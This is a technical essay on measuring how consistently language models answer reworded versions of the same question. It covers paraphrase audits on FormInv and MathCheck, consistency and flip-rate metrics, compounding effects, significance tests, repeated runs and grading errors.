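Lean verified the originals but not the 657 restatements. For those, Thomas and Thomas relied on computer algebra, templates and human review, and then an audit. The audit tests nine models on each original and its restatement, and flags the restatement if at least six of them get the original right but the restatement wrong. With four models, the threshold is three. When most models make this same switch from right to wrong, the restatement is more likely to be at fault than the models. Each run of the audit costs less than $10.

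The threshold calculation depends on the models making their mistakes independently. If each of nine models recognises a faulty statement 85% of the time, at least six will reject it 96.6% of the time. Thomas and Thomas give 99.9%, which is too high. They concede that the models' errors are correlated, so even 96.6% is only a rough guide.

In a first version with 50 theorems, the audit flagged 11 restatements. Two people also annotated 30 restatements, including 15 with changed connectives, and found that 7 of those 15 were wrong, all of which the audit had flagged. Removing those seven cut the failure rate on connectives from 22.2% to about 11%, so roughly half of the models' apparent weakness on connectives came from wrong restatements.

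One of the theorems says that

if a divides m and a divides n, then a divides m + n.

The original theorem says that if a number divides each of two numbers, it divides their sum. GPT-4o restated it as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each." "Exactly when" means "if and only if", so the restatement also claims the converse, that any number dividing the sum divides both parts. This is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Claude, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek all judged the restatement false, but the answer key marked all three wrong. Checking entailment in both directions should catch this error, because the theorem follows from the restatement but the restatement does not follow from the theorem. Checking only whether the theorem follows from the restatement would miss it.

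Other faults are easier to overlook. One theorem, that |x|² = x², holds in the number systems specified in the Lean version. GPT-4o restated it for just "a number", but it fails for the imaginary number i, since |i|² is 1 and i² is −1.

### The MathCheck re-ranking

Thomas and Thomas then used four models to apply the audit to MathCheck's 129 pairs of original and reworded problems. The audit flagged four rewordings, or 3.1%. The table shows how many pairs each model got entirely right, calculated from the published percentages.

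| | All 129 pairs | Without the 4 flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

GPT-4o dropped from second place to fourth. The models had been one pair apart, so almost any small change could have reordered them, but published rankings are often this close.

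It is less clear that GPT-4o deserved to drop. With a panel of four models, the audit flags a pair only when at most one model got the rewording right, and removing the pair can only hurt that model. GPT-4o was that model in three of the four pairs. In one of them, the expected answer was 200 feet, which is how far a throw goes beyond a certain range, and the other three models gave 1,200 feet, the length of the throw. Thomas and Thomas blame the wordy rewriting, but if the reworded question still asked for the extra distance, GPT-4o read it better than the others. With that pair restored, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 would tie at 120 out of 126.

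Another flagged rewording changed "0.5 hours" to "30 minutes". All four models multiplied by 30 and got 2,100, but the answer key had 35. The two durations are equal, so all four models missed a unit conversion, unless the rewording had also dropped the unit of the answer.

### What the audit gets wrong

These two cases point to the audit's most serious weakness, which is that it can remove evidence of a failing the models share. Thomas and Thomas report that several models accepted the false claim that A = B whenever A ∩ B = A, which fails for A = {1} and B = {1, 2}. The question itself is valid. But if six of nine models had answered a plainer version correctly and this one incorrectly, the rule would have flagged this one. An evaluator who deleted every flagged variant would then have made the models look more robust because they shared the same problem.

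The audit also misses any error that doesn't change the statement's truth value. If GPT-4o had changed "divides the sum" to "divides the difference", the result would be a different theorem that is also true, and the models would correctly answer "true" to both. Thomas and Thomas tested the audit on ten purpose-built paraphrases. It flagged all eight whose truth value no longer matched the label, but missed one that turned a false statement into a different false statement.

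A model can answer a faulty rewording as if it were the original question, which hides the fault. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck pairs by hand and found four faulty rewordings that the audit had not flagged. That is 10%, about three times the rate that the audit found. In one pair, the original says that Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's 125 pounds, which makes 498. The rewording is garbled, and its most natural reading gives 998, but the models still answered 498. They may have inferred the intended meaning, or the original may have been in their training data.

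Seven of the 15 connective paraphrases (47%) were faulty, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 73%. It also covers only one family and one generating model. The two annotators agreed only moderately on the 30 restatements they annotated (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their disagreements by discussion. An evaluator can't assume that this rate, or MathCheck's 3.1%, applies to a new test set.

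### A procedure

People therefore still have to read every variant the audit flags and a sample of those it doesn't. For each flagged variant, they have to decide whether the wording or the models are at fault. An evaluator could work in this order.

1. Generate variants with rules where rules are enough, and otherwise with a language model that is not under test. Keep every candidate, including the bad ones.
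2. Compute the edit distance of each pair and throw out near-copies in families that are supposed to reword the question. For rule-based edits, use a script to confirm that only the intended part changed.
3. Run two-way entailment or a judge model on the rest, after mixing in about 50 pairs with a small change that alters the answer, such as "at least" to "more than". If the judge passes more than a few of these, don't rely on it for that family.
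4. Have two people read a random sample of at least 100 surviving variants per family before anyone sees the models' answers. Each reader should answer the variant first and only then look at the original. If they find no faults in n variants, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 3% for 100 variants and 1% for 300. The sample has to be this large in each family: the researchers behind *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* inspected 100 pairs and found no faults, but spread evenly over four styles of rewriting, that only limits the rate in any one style to about 12%. With eight families and a minute per variant, 100 each takes a reader about 13 hours. If more than one or two in 100 are faulty, fix the generator or read the whole family.
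5. Run the models and collect the variants that most of them fail after passing the original. Shuffle these with an equal number of other variants, so that the readers don't know which is which, and remove a variant only if a reader can say what changed in its meaning.
6. For each family, report how many variants were generated, how many each check rejected, how many faults the readers found and how many variants remain. Give the scores with and without the variants removed in step 5, and publish the rejected ones with the reasons. Compare the edit distances of the rejected and remaining variants too, since a strict check may throw out the boldest rewordings and leave an easier test.

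## Scoring consistency separately from accuracy

Once the variants have passed their checks, the evaluator runs the model and gets a grid of answers, with a row for each question and a column for each version. Here is an invented grid for five arithmetic problems, each in its original form and three variants.

| Question | Correct answer | Original | Typing errors | Paraphrase | Irrelevant sentence |
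|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Right out of 5 | | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Let k be the number of versions, including the original, so k = 4 here. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model gets right (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and 0), and let aⱼ be the model's accuracy on version j (60%, 80%, 60% and 40%). Seven common measures then have the following values.

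| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | average of pᵢ over questions | 12/20 = 60% |
| Worst-variant accuracy | smallest aⱼ | 40% |
| Spread | largest aⱼ − smallest aⱼ | 40 points |
| Pairwise agreement | share of pairs of versions with the same answer, averaged over questions | 19/30 = 63% |
| All-variants accuracy | share of questions with pᵢ = 1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Within-question standard deviation | average of √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) | 0.27 |
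| Conditional flip rate | among questions right in the original, share with pᵢ < 1 | 2/3 = 67% |

### What each measure rewards

Mean accuracy counts correct answers regardless of which questions or versions they come from, so it could not separate Models A and B in the first section. Worst-variant accuracy is high only when a model does well on every version. Spread is zero whenever a model is equally accurate on every version, even if it fails different questions each time. Model B has a spread of zero, although it changes its answer to every question.

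Spread also increases when a change improves accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found that, averaged over six benchmarks, no kind of paraphrase lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, but its spread was still 3.2 points because some paraphrases raised its accuracy. The worst score also falls and the spread grows as an evaluator adds versions. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of six versions of 100 questions and its errors are independent, chance alone will put about 10 points between its best and worst scores.

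Pairwise agreement can be computed without an answer key. Question 3 has six pairs of versions, and only one pair agrees (the two 30s), so it scores 1/6. Question 5 scores 1 because all four versions get the same wrong answer. Faghih and colleagues compute the chance of disagreement as 1 − ΣP², where P is the share of versions giving each answer. This formula also counts each version as agreeing with itself, which makes the model look steadier and gives 72.5% agreement on this grid. Multiplying the disagreement by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of versions, corrects this. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a simpler score, the share of versions that give the most common answer. This score also needs no key, and it averages 80% here.

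Srikanth and colleagues measure agreement in correctness instead, so they need the key, and two different wrong answers count as agreeing. Their formula is

P_C = 1 − 2 × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

which gives 0.75 for the grid. Accuracy limits how low this score can go. With mean accuracy A, the minimum is 1 − 2A(1 − A), or 0.68 at 80% accuracy and 0.92 at 96%. A score of 0.92 is therefore the worst possible result for a model that is 96% accurate, but a good one for a model that is 80% accurate.

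One way to allow for this is to divide the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) by A(1 − A), the total variance in correctness. This gives the share of the variance that arises between versions of the same question, which is 0% for Model A, 100% for Model B and 0.125/0.24 = 52% for the grid. Srikanth and colleagues use this ratio, as do Romanou and colleagues, who treat the variance between versions as an upper limit on the effect of wording because, with a single run, some of that variance may come from random sampling.

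All-variants accuracy suits a user who needs the right answer to every version of a question. However, a model can score low either because its answers change between versions or because it gives the same wrong answer to all of them, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two.

The within-question standard deviation is zero when the model is always right or always wrong on a question and peaks at 0.5 when it is right half the time. Thomas and Thomas call it the Invariance Gap. They found that its average over questions had a correlation of −0.965 with accuracy across nine models, and they consider this an algebraic necessity. But accuracy determines the standard deviation only for a single question. The average over questions is 0 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B, although both have the same accuracy. The average can be at most √(A(1 − A)), where A is accuracy, so more accurate models have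 less room to vary.

The conditional flip rate ignores questions 4 and 5, which the model got wrong in their original form. Definitions of a flip differ. Faghih and colleagues count one only if the model's most common result over all versions is wrong, so none of the three eligible questions flips under their definition. The definition also affects the measured rate on real data. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 mini's most common result differed from its original result for 2.7% of questions, but 15.9% had at least two different results among their versions.

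Dividing one accuracy by another is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Applied to all three variants in the grid, this formula gives the model a perfect score because both accuracies are 60%, even though its answer changed on three of the five questions.

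### How small accuracy gaps become large consistency gaps

All-variants accuracy falls quickly even when wording has no special effect. If a model gets each version right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k versions right with probability

p × p × … × p = pᵏ.

If errors are independent across six versions of each question, a model that is 96.4% accurate gets all six versions right for 0.964⁶ = 80% of questions, while one that is 86.0% accurate does so for 0.860⁶ = 40%. A 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a 40-point gap in this score, even though the models don't differ in invariance beyond what their accuracy already shows.

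Those are the accuracies of DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on FormInv, the set of reworded theorems from the previous section. Thomas and Thomas tested nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 366 statements of 50 theorems. The last column shows p⁶ for each model.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Within-question standard deviation | All-variants accuracy | Expected from p⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 0.069 | 82% | 80% |
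| o4-mini | 96.4% | 0.076 | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 0.084 | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 0.087 | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 0.070 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 0.107 | 74% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 0.088 | 78% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 0.135 | 66% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 0.194 | 50% | 40% |

The observed gap between DeepSeek V3 and Haiku is 32 points, smaller than the 40 that multiplication alone predicts, so it is not evidence that Haiku is unusually sensitive to wording for a model with its accuracy.

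Because theorems have different numbers of versions, p⁶ is only an approximation, so Thomas and Thomas also ran a permutation test. For each model, they shuffled the right and wrong marks across all the statements and counted the theorems with only right marks, repeating this 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy and the number of versions per theorem but breaks any link between marks for the same theorem. In the shuffled data, the gap between the best and worst models averaged 40.3 points.

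On average, all-variants accuracy was about 9 points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, and for six of the eight models in this test, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A model that fails one version of a theorem is therefore more likely to fail another. GPT-4o's roughly 21 errors fell on only 9 theorems, while o4-mini's roughly 13 errors fell on 10, so GPT-4o had higher all-variants accuracy despite its lower mean accuracy.

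At a given accuracy, a model is more consistent across wordings if its errors cluster on the same questions. At 80% accuracy over five wordings, independent errors would give an all-variants accuracy of 0.8⁵ = 33%. Model A, whose errors all fall on two questions, scores 80%, and Model B, whose errors are spread as evenly as possible, scores 0%. A result above the shuffled baseline indicates some of the clustering seen in Model A. The simplest explanation for it is that some theorems are hard in any wording.

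The shuffle also mixes the perturbation families. If one family is much harder than the rest, its errors are spread across many theorems and lower all-variants accuracy towards the baseline or below it, which can hide clustering. Shuffling marks only within each family would avoid this.

### Flips on questions the model can answer

The conditional flip rate is meant to remove the effect of ability by counting only questions that the model got right in their original form. Thomas and Thomas also left out the restatements that their audit had flagged. They compared the models on the same questions, using the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 flipped on 4.7% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41.9%.

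These percentages correspond to 2 and 18 theorems. The paper's 95% interval for Haiku runs from 27% to 54%, and a standard exact interval for 2 out of 43 runs from about 1% to 16%, so the difference between the two models is clear, but its size is uncertain. The paper reports that Haiku flips about nine times as often. In the larger set of 103 theorems, the ratio was about four, with rates of 41.7% and 9.5% on the 84 theorems that all models got right. Thomas and Thomas call this larger set independent, but it contains the original 50 theorems. Most of the other models differed too little to be ranked, and repeated sampling confirmed Haiku as the outlier.

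Since every theorem in FormInv is true, a model that always answered "true" would never flip its answer. Thomas and Thomas tested for this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote a false counterpart to each of the 50 theorems by making one subtle change, such as dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one, and had both the true and false versions paraphrased.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
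|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaged over true and false statements | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| All-variants accuracy, true theorems | 74% | 50% |
| All-variants accuracy, false counterparts | 86% | 82% |
| Conditional flip rate, true theorems | 12.8% | 39.6% |
| Conditional flip rate, false counterparts | 6.7% | 14.6% |

Neither model always answers "true", since that would give 50% in the first row. The controls also show that Haiku mostly flips from "true" to "false". Thomas and Thomas take this to mean that rewording makes a model stop affirming theorems it can otherwise identify as true. But a model that tends to answer "false" to odd-sounding statements would produce the same pattern. The gap between the two models is 27 points on true theorems and 8 on false ones, so a benchmark with equal numbers of each would have shown a much smaller gap.

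The conditional flip rate is also related to ability. Thomas and Thomas report a rank correlation of −0.57 between the rate and accuracy on the original wording, which means that more accurate models tend to flip less. In the abstract on the conference website, they cite this figure but call the rate "largely orthogonal to accuracy", a description that would fit a correlation near zero. In the full paper, they give the same figure and say that the rate still tracks capability, which is the better reading. The correlation itself is uncertain because there are so few models.

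### Conditioning does not stop the compounding

Thomas and Thomas argue that, because every theorem in the calculation is one the model gets right, the objection about pᵏ "cannot be stated". It can. Conditioning removes questions that the model got wrong in their original form, but a question still counts as flipped if any one of its variants fails. If each of m variants flips with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip is

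1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 3%, the conditional flip rate is 17% for six variants and 31% for twelve, so doubling the number of variants nearly doubles the rate for the same model.

Compounding again magnifies the differences between models. All the models were right on the original wording of the 43 theorems, but their accuracy over all the statements of those theorems ranged from 87% to 97%. If two models failed 13% and 3% of variants independently, six variants would give them conditional flip rates of 57% and 17%, another gap of 40 points. The observed gap was 37 points. The comparison is rough because the published accuracies don't describe exactly the set of variants used to calculate the flip rates, but it shows that compounding can still produce a large gap when only theorems answered correctly in their original wording are counted.

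A second problem is that a model can answer correctly without knowing the theorem. A model that guesses "true" or "false" at random will get the original right half the time. The calculation includes all of these lucky answers, and with six variants, 98% of them will appear to flip on at least one.

The simplest remedy is to report the flip rate per variant as well. In the grid at the start of this section, the three questions that the model got right in their original form have nine variants in total. The model got three of those variants wrong, so the flip rate is 33% per variant, compared with 67% per question. Adding more variants of the same difficulty makes the per-variant estimate more precise but doesn't raise it. Anyone who uses the per-question rate should draw the same number of variants for every question and every model, and state that number.

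Measures based on the most common result are also less affected by how strictly paraphrases are filtered. On school arithmetic problems, Faghih and colleagues used a stricter filter that cut the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 4.4. The share of questions on which GPT-4o's most common result differed from its original result fell only from 2.9% to 2.7%. However, such measures do not detect a model that fails on one wording in five.

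### Testing whether a difference is more than chance

Each question appears in every version, so the right tests compare a model's answers to the same question across versions. McNemar's test does this for two versions, such as 200 questions in their original form and as paraphrases.

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 22 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 20 |

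Accuracy falls from 172/200 (86%) to 158/200 (79%). The 170 questions where both results match carry no information about which version is harder, so the test uses only the other 30. If the versions were equally hard, about half of those would go each way. With b = 22 changes from right to wrong and c = 8 from wrong to right,

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 14²/30 = 6.53.

A value at least this large would occur about 1% of the time if the versions were equally hard, so the paraphrases probably lower accuracy.

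When fewer than about 25 questions change, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly, treating each change as a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where a new method solves eight that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. The chance that nine tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, or 3.9%. If only five questions change, the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, because even five changes in the same direction give 6%.

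Cochran's Q extends this to more than two versions. Let Gⱼ be the number of questions right in version j, Ḡ the average of those numbers, and Lᵢ the number of versions of question i that the model got right. Then

Q = k(k − 1) Σⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ)² / Σᵢ Lᵢ(k − Lᵢ).

For the grid of five questions, this is 4 × 3 × 2/10 = 2.4. The reference distribution is chi-squared with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, which gives values above 2.4 about half the time. Five questions are too few for this approximation, but the result suggests that a spread of 40 points means little in such a small test.

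Both tests detect only differences in accuracy between versions, so they can miss a model that isn't invariant. If 15 questions had changed in each direction in the McNemar example, χ² would be zero, although the model's result would have changed on 30 questions. Thomas and Thomas are mistaken to present these as tests of whether the within-question standard deviation is zero, since a single reproducible flip is enough to show that it isn't.

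They also propose running Cochran's Q separately for each theorem, with a stricter threshold to allow for 103 tests. This can't work with one run of one model, because each theorem's grid has only one row. Q then equals k − 1 whenever the row contains both right and wrong answers, regardless of how many there are of each. For seven versions, Q = 6, which is never significant. The test needs several rows per theorem, from repeated runs or from different models.

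The tests also assume that the rows are independent, and designs with several factors often break this assumption. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, asked six models to edit small programs in machine code. The models saw each of 100 tasks with five levels of information about the source code, and at each level with and without a readable listing of the machine instructions. These additions are meant to help, so this isn't an invariance test, but the statistics are the same. Chacón Sartori used McNemar's test for the listing and Cochran's Q for the five levels, and cautions that the pairs are not fully independent. Each task supplies five pairs per model, so the 500 pairs contain less information than pairs from 500 separate tasks would.

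*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* uses a regression method, generalised estimating equations, to account for correlation among variants of the same question. The bootstrap is a simpler way to get confidence intervals. The evaluator draws whole questions, with all their variants, at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing individual answers instead would treat six versions of one question as six separate questions and make the interval too narrow.

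The number of questions therefore matters more than the number of variants. For an all-variants accuracy of about 75%, Thomas and Thomas give a 95% interval of ±18 points with 20 theorems, ±12 with 50, ±8 with 100 and ±6 with 200.

### Why rankings reverse between families

The model that loses the least accuracy under one family of perturbations may not lose the least under another. Romanou and colleagues took the largest drop in accuracy within each family and averaged it over six benchmarks. When they padded prompts with extra characters, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 0.8. When they paraphrased prompts, Claude lost 0.4 and GPT-5 lost 5.7. Across all their models and benchmarks, a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

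A combined score can hide such a reversal, because the ranking then depends on the weights. If an evaluator combines only these two families, GPT-5 ranks as more robust when padding has more than 83% of the weight, and Claude does otherwise. In general, if neither of two models is at least as good as the other in every family, either can be ranked above the other by changing the weights. Thomas and Thomas found that none of their nine models was at least as good as all the others in all eight families. They conclude that whoever chooses the families also chooses the ranking. That goes a little too far, because no weighting can rank a model above one that beats it in every family.

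Thomas and Thomas's main example shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the weights, and how little data may lie behind a reversal in that ranking. When they reversed the order of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of the statements, which works out to 2 of 12, and GPT-4o failed on none. When they replaced terms with their definitions, GPT-4o failed on 10% (5 of 50) and Sonnet on 6% (3 of 50). If the statements are pooled, the models tie at 5 failures out of 62. If the two families get equal weight, GPT-4o does much better, with an average failure rate of 5% against Sonnet's 11%. But two failures against none is well within chance, and in the larger set of theorems, Sonnet's failure rate on reversed comparisons was half as high. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about ranking reversals that involve their smallest families.

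When families overlap, a plain average gives their shared weaknesses extra weight. If synonyms and paraphrases trip up a model on the same questions, for example, the average counts that weakness twice. *BenchScope* (2026) examines the same problem in a ranking of more than 4,500 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Two of the six ranked the models almost identically, and removing one of those two dropped the leading model to fourth place. With random weights, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models reached the top. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. Among thousands of models, the leads at the top are presumably tiny, so first place is much less stable than the ranking as a whole.

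No set of weights is neutral, but an evaluator can base them on how the model will be used. A service whose customers type on their phones has reason to give typing errors more weight, and can estimate how much more from the messages it receives. Averaging is the wrong approach for a family in which failures are rare but very harmful. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a high average could hide an occasional disaster.

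A report on an invariance test should therefore list

- the number of questions, the number of versions of each, and whether the original counts as a version,
- accuracy on the original and on each family separately, with the number of variants in each,
- all-variants accuracy next to the value expected from pᵏ or, better, from shuffled marks,
- the conditional flip rate per variant and per question, with the number of questions that qualified,
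- the number of changes in each direction, from right to wrong and from wrong to right,
- pairwise agreement between the answers themselves, which also covers questions that the model gets wrong,
- intervals that come from resampling whole questions,
- the treatment of missing or unreadable replies, because leaving them out can make a model that often fails to answer look consistent,
- the weights behind any combined score, fixed before the results are known, and whether the ranking survives other reasonable weights.

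## Telling unstable answers from chance and grading errors

Before attributing a changed result to the new wording, an evaluator has to rule out chance and grading errors. Replies are partly random, so the model might have answered the original question differently on a second try. The model may also have been right both times, with the grading program failing to recognise one of the answers.

### What chance alone produces

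Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9, whatever the wording. If an evaluator runs the original and one variant once each, exactly one of the two results is right with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Keeping only questions that the model got right in their original form, as the conditional flip rate does, doesn't solve the problem. The model still fails 10% of single variants, and it fails at least one of six variants for 47% of questions (1 − 0.9⁶). Its accuracy also seems to drop from 100% on the originals to 90% on the variants, but only because the evaluator removed the originals that the model got wrong.

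Many evaluators try to remove chance by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the system chooses each token, to zero. The system then always picks the most likely token. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated requests still produced different outputs at this setting. With FormInv, however, Thomas and Thomas found that repeating a theorem's original wording at temperature zero almost never changed the answer. They correctly conclude that the paraphrases caused the variation between wordings, but an answer can be repeatable even when the model gives the alternative nearly the same probability. A model that gives "true" a probability of 51% and "false" 49% will output "true" every time at temperature zero, and almost any edit could change its answer to "false". Such a change mostly shows that the model's probabilities for the theorem were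 nearly even.

### Repeating the original as often as the variants

The remedy is to estimate how often the model succeeds on each version.

1. Choose the temperature that users will have, and turn off any cache that returns stored replies.
2. Run the original n times and each variant n times, in mixed order, so that an update to the model halfway through affects all versions alike.
3. For each version, divide the number of right answers by n to estimate the probability of success.
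4. Compare each variant's estimate with the original's, and combine the differences over all questions.

A handful of runs on a single question reveals only large effects. Suppose the model gets the original right in all eight runs and a variant right in four of eight. By an exact test, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the two versions were equally hard. If the model got the variant right in only three runs, the figure would be 2.6%. To detect smaller effects, the evaluator has to pool many questions.

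One can also compare rates of disagreement. Let p be the probability of a right answer to the original and q the probability for the variant. Two runs of the original differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the variant with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

(p − q)².

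For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the original and the variant disagree 42% of the time. Repeats of the original disagree with each other 18% of the time and repeats of the variant 48%, for an average of 33%. The disagreement between original and variant exceeds that average by 9 percentage points, which equals (0.9 − 0.6)².

Jiang and Zhai ran such a control on their yes-or-no questions about who stands in front of whom. GPT-5 had its reasoning set to the minimum.

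| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the prompt is reworded | 87.9% | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Same answer when the prompt is repeated | 96.4% | 93.7% | 75.1% |
| Difference | 8.5 points | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |

The drop from repeating a prompt to rewording it is about the same for all three models. GPT-5-mini looks far more sensitive to wording in the first row, but it also changes its answer a quarter of the time when the prompt stays exactly the same. This comparison is approximate, since the reworded prompts may be noisier than the originals. An excess of 8 points is still substantial, because it corresponds to a typical difference of √0.08, or 28 points, between the two probabilities of success. This instability is not visible in GPT-5-mini's accuracy, which was 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on the reworded ones, because 278 changes from right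 to wrong offset most of the 314 from wrong to right.

A stricter rule needs only two runs per condition. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), which examines how a system's answers change with the documents it can search, counts a flip as stable only if the two runs agree within each condition and disagree across conditions. If all wrong answers count as the same, a model with a 0.9 chance of success on each run would meet this rule by chance in 1.6% of cases (2 × 0.9² × 0.1²), compared with 18% for single runs.

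### Repeated runs on FormInv

Thomas and Thomas ran each FormInv statement eight times at a temperature of 0.7. They call a flip systematic if the model got the reworded theorem right in at most two of the eight runs, and stochastic if it did so in three to five.

Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 37.5% of the theorems it answered correctly in their original wording, and 35.4% had a systematic flip. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%. The two rates differ by one theorem for each model, so most of the flips were reproducible. The 95% intervals for the systematic rates (22.9% to 50.0% for Haiku and 2.1% to 19.1% for Sonnet) don't overlap.

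The 0.9 baseline can't account for this, because a model with that chance of success would get two or fewer right out of eight on only about one in 43,000 variants. Guessing is harder to exclude. A model that guessed with a 50% chance of success on every run would have a 14% chance of a "systematic" flip on each variant, and a 61% chance of at least one such flip across six variants. The definition uses only the success rate on the reworded theorem. Comparing that rate with the success rate on the original theorem, over the same number of runs, would identify theorems where the model was also guessing on the original.

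Thomas and Thomas say that Haiku's interval is separate from every other model's, but DeepSeek R1's interval of 8.2% to 30.6% overlaps it. R1's rate of 18.4% comes from a single run, because R1 is a reasoning model with no usable temperature setting. The other models with reported rates ranged from 4.0% to 10.6%.

### Comparing one kind of change with another

Repeated runs can show that a model does worse on a variant than on the original by more than chance, but not which feature of the variant is responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. Without this comparison, one could easily report the 14.9% as gender bias.

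They recommend comparing a targeted change with paraphrases that alter about the same share of the tokens. When they applied this to a medical benchmark that had seemed to show sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method still confirmed a clear gender bias in how models guess occupations from biographies. An evaluator who claims that a model is especially sensitive to synonyms, for example, needs the same kind of comparison with other edits of similar size.

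### What an average difference near zero establishes

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tests whether answers stay the same when an extra sentence comes before the question. In one example, a sentence about tourists visiting a castle comes before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The added sentences are supposed to be neutral, neither giving away the answer nor pointing to a wrong one.

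To check this, they gave 26 models a set of high-school statistics questions and drew 30 answers to each question with the added sentences and 30 without. They then calculated

Δ = right answers with the added sentences − right answers without.

Δ would have tended to be positive if the sentences had given away answers, and negative if they had misled the models. The values for all 26 models centred near zero.

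This is good evidence that the sentences don't systematically help or hurt on this benchmark. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that every sentence is neutral. The sentences may still have affected the models' answers, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Even on a single question, a Δ of zero could result from one sentence helping and another hurting.

The spread of Δ is more informative than its average. For a question the model gets right with probability 0.9 in both conditions, the standard deviation of Δ is √(2 × 30 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 2.3, so a difference of ten answers would be very unlikely by chance. A second batch of 30 answers to the unchanged question would measure this chance variation without assuming a probability. If Δ varied much more than the difference between those two batches, the sentences would be affecting individual questions in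 ways that cancel out in the average.

The paper's main results allow an indirect comparison of this kind. Wu and colleagues score each answer by how little the model's replies shift when the sentences are added, then measure how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. On arithmetic word problems, this happened 91.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a score based on repeating the same prompt. On the statistics questions, the figures were 59.7% and 57.7%, so adding the sentences separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than repetition did.

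### Right answers that the grader marks wrong

A perfectly steady model can look unstable if the grader makes more mistakes on replies to one wording than another. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time under two wordings, but the second leads it to write longer replies, and the grading program marks a tenth of the correct ones wrong. The measured accuracies are then 80% and 72%.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies, some of which found very large effects of formatting, comes from two kinds of automatic grading. Likelihood scoring doesn't read a reply but checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability. Rigid answer matching looks for a particular form of words. One common matching score, for example, gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

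The study tested seven models: four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It used six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and set the temperature to zero. A template is the fixed text around a question. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the requested reply format. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as a judge. It was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the answer in the reply matched the correct one.

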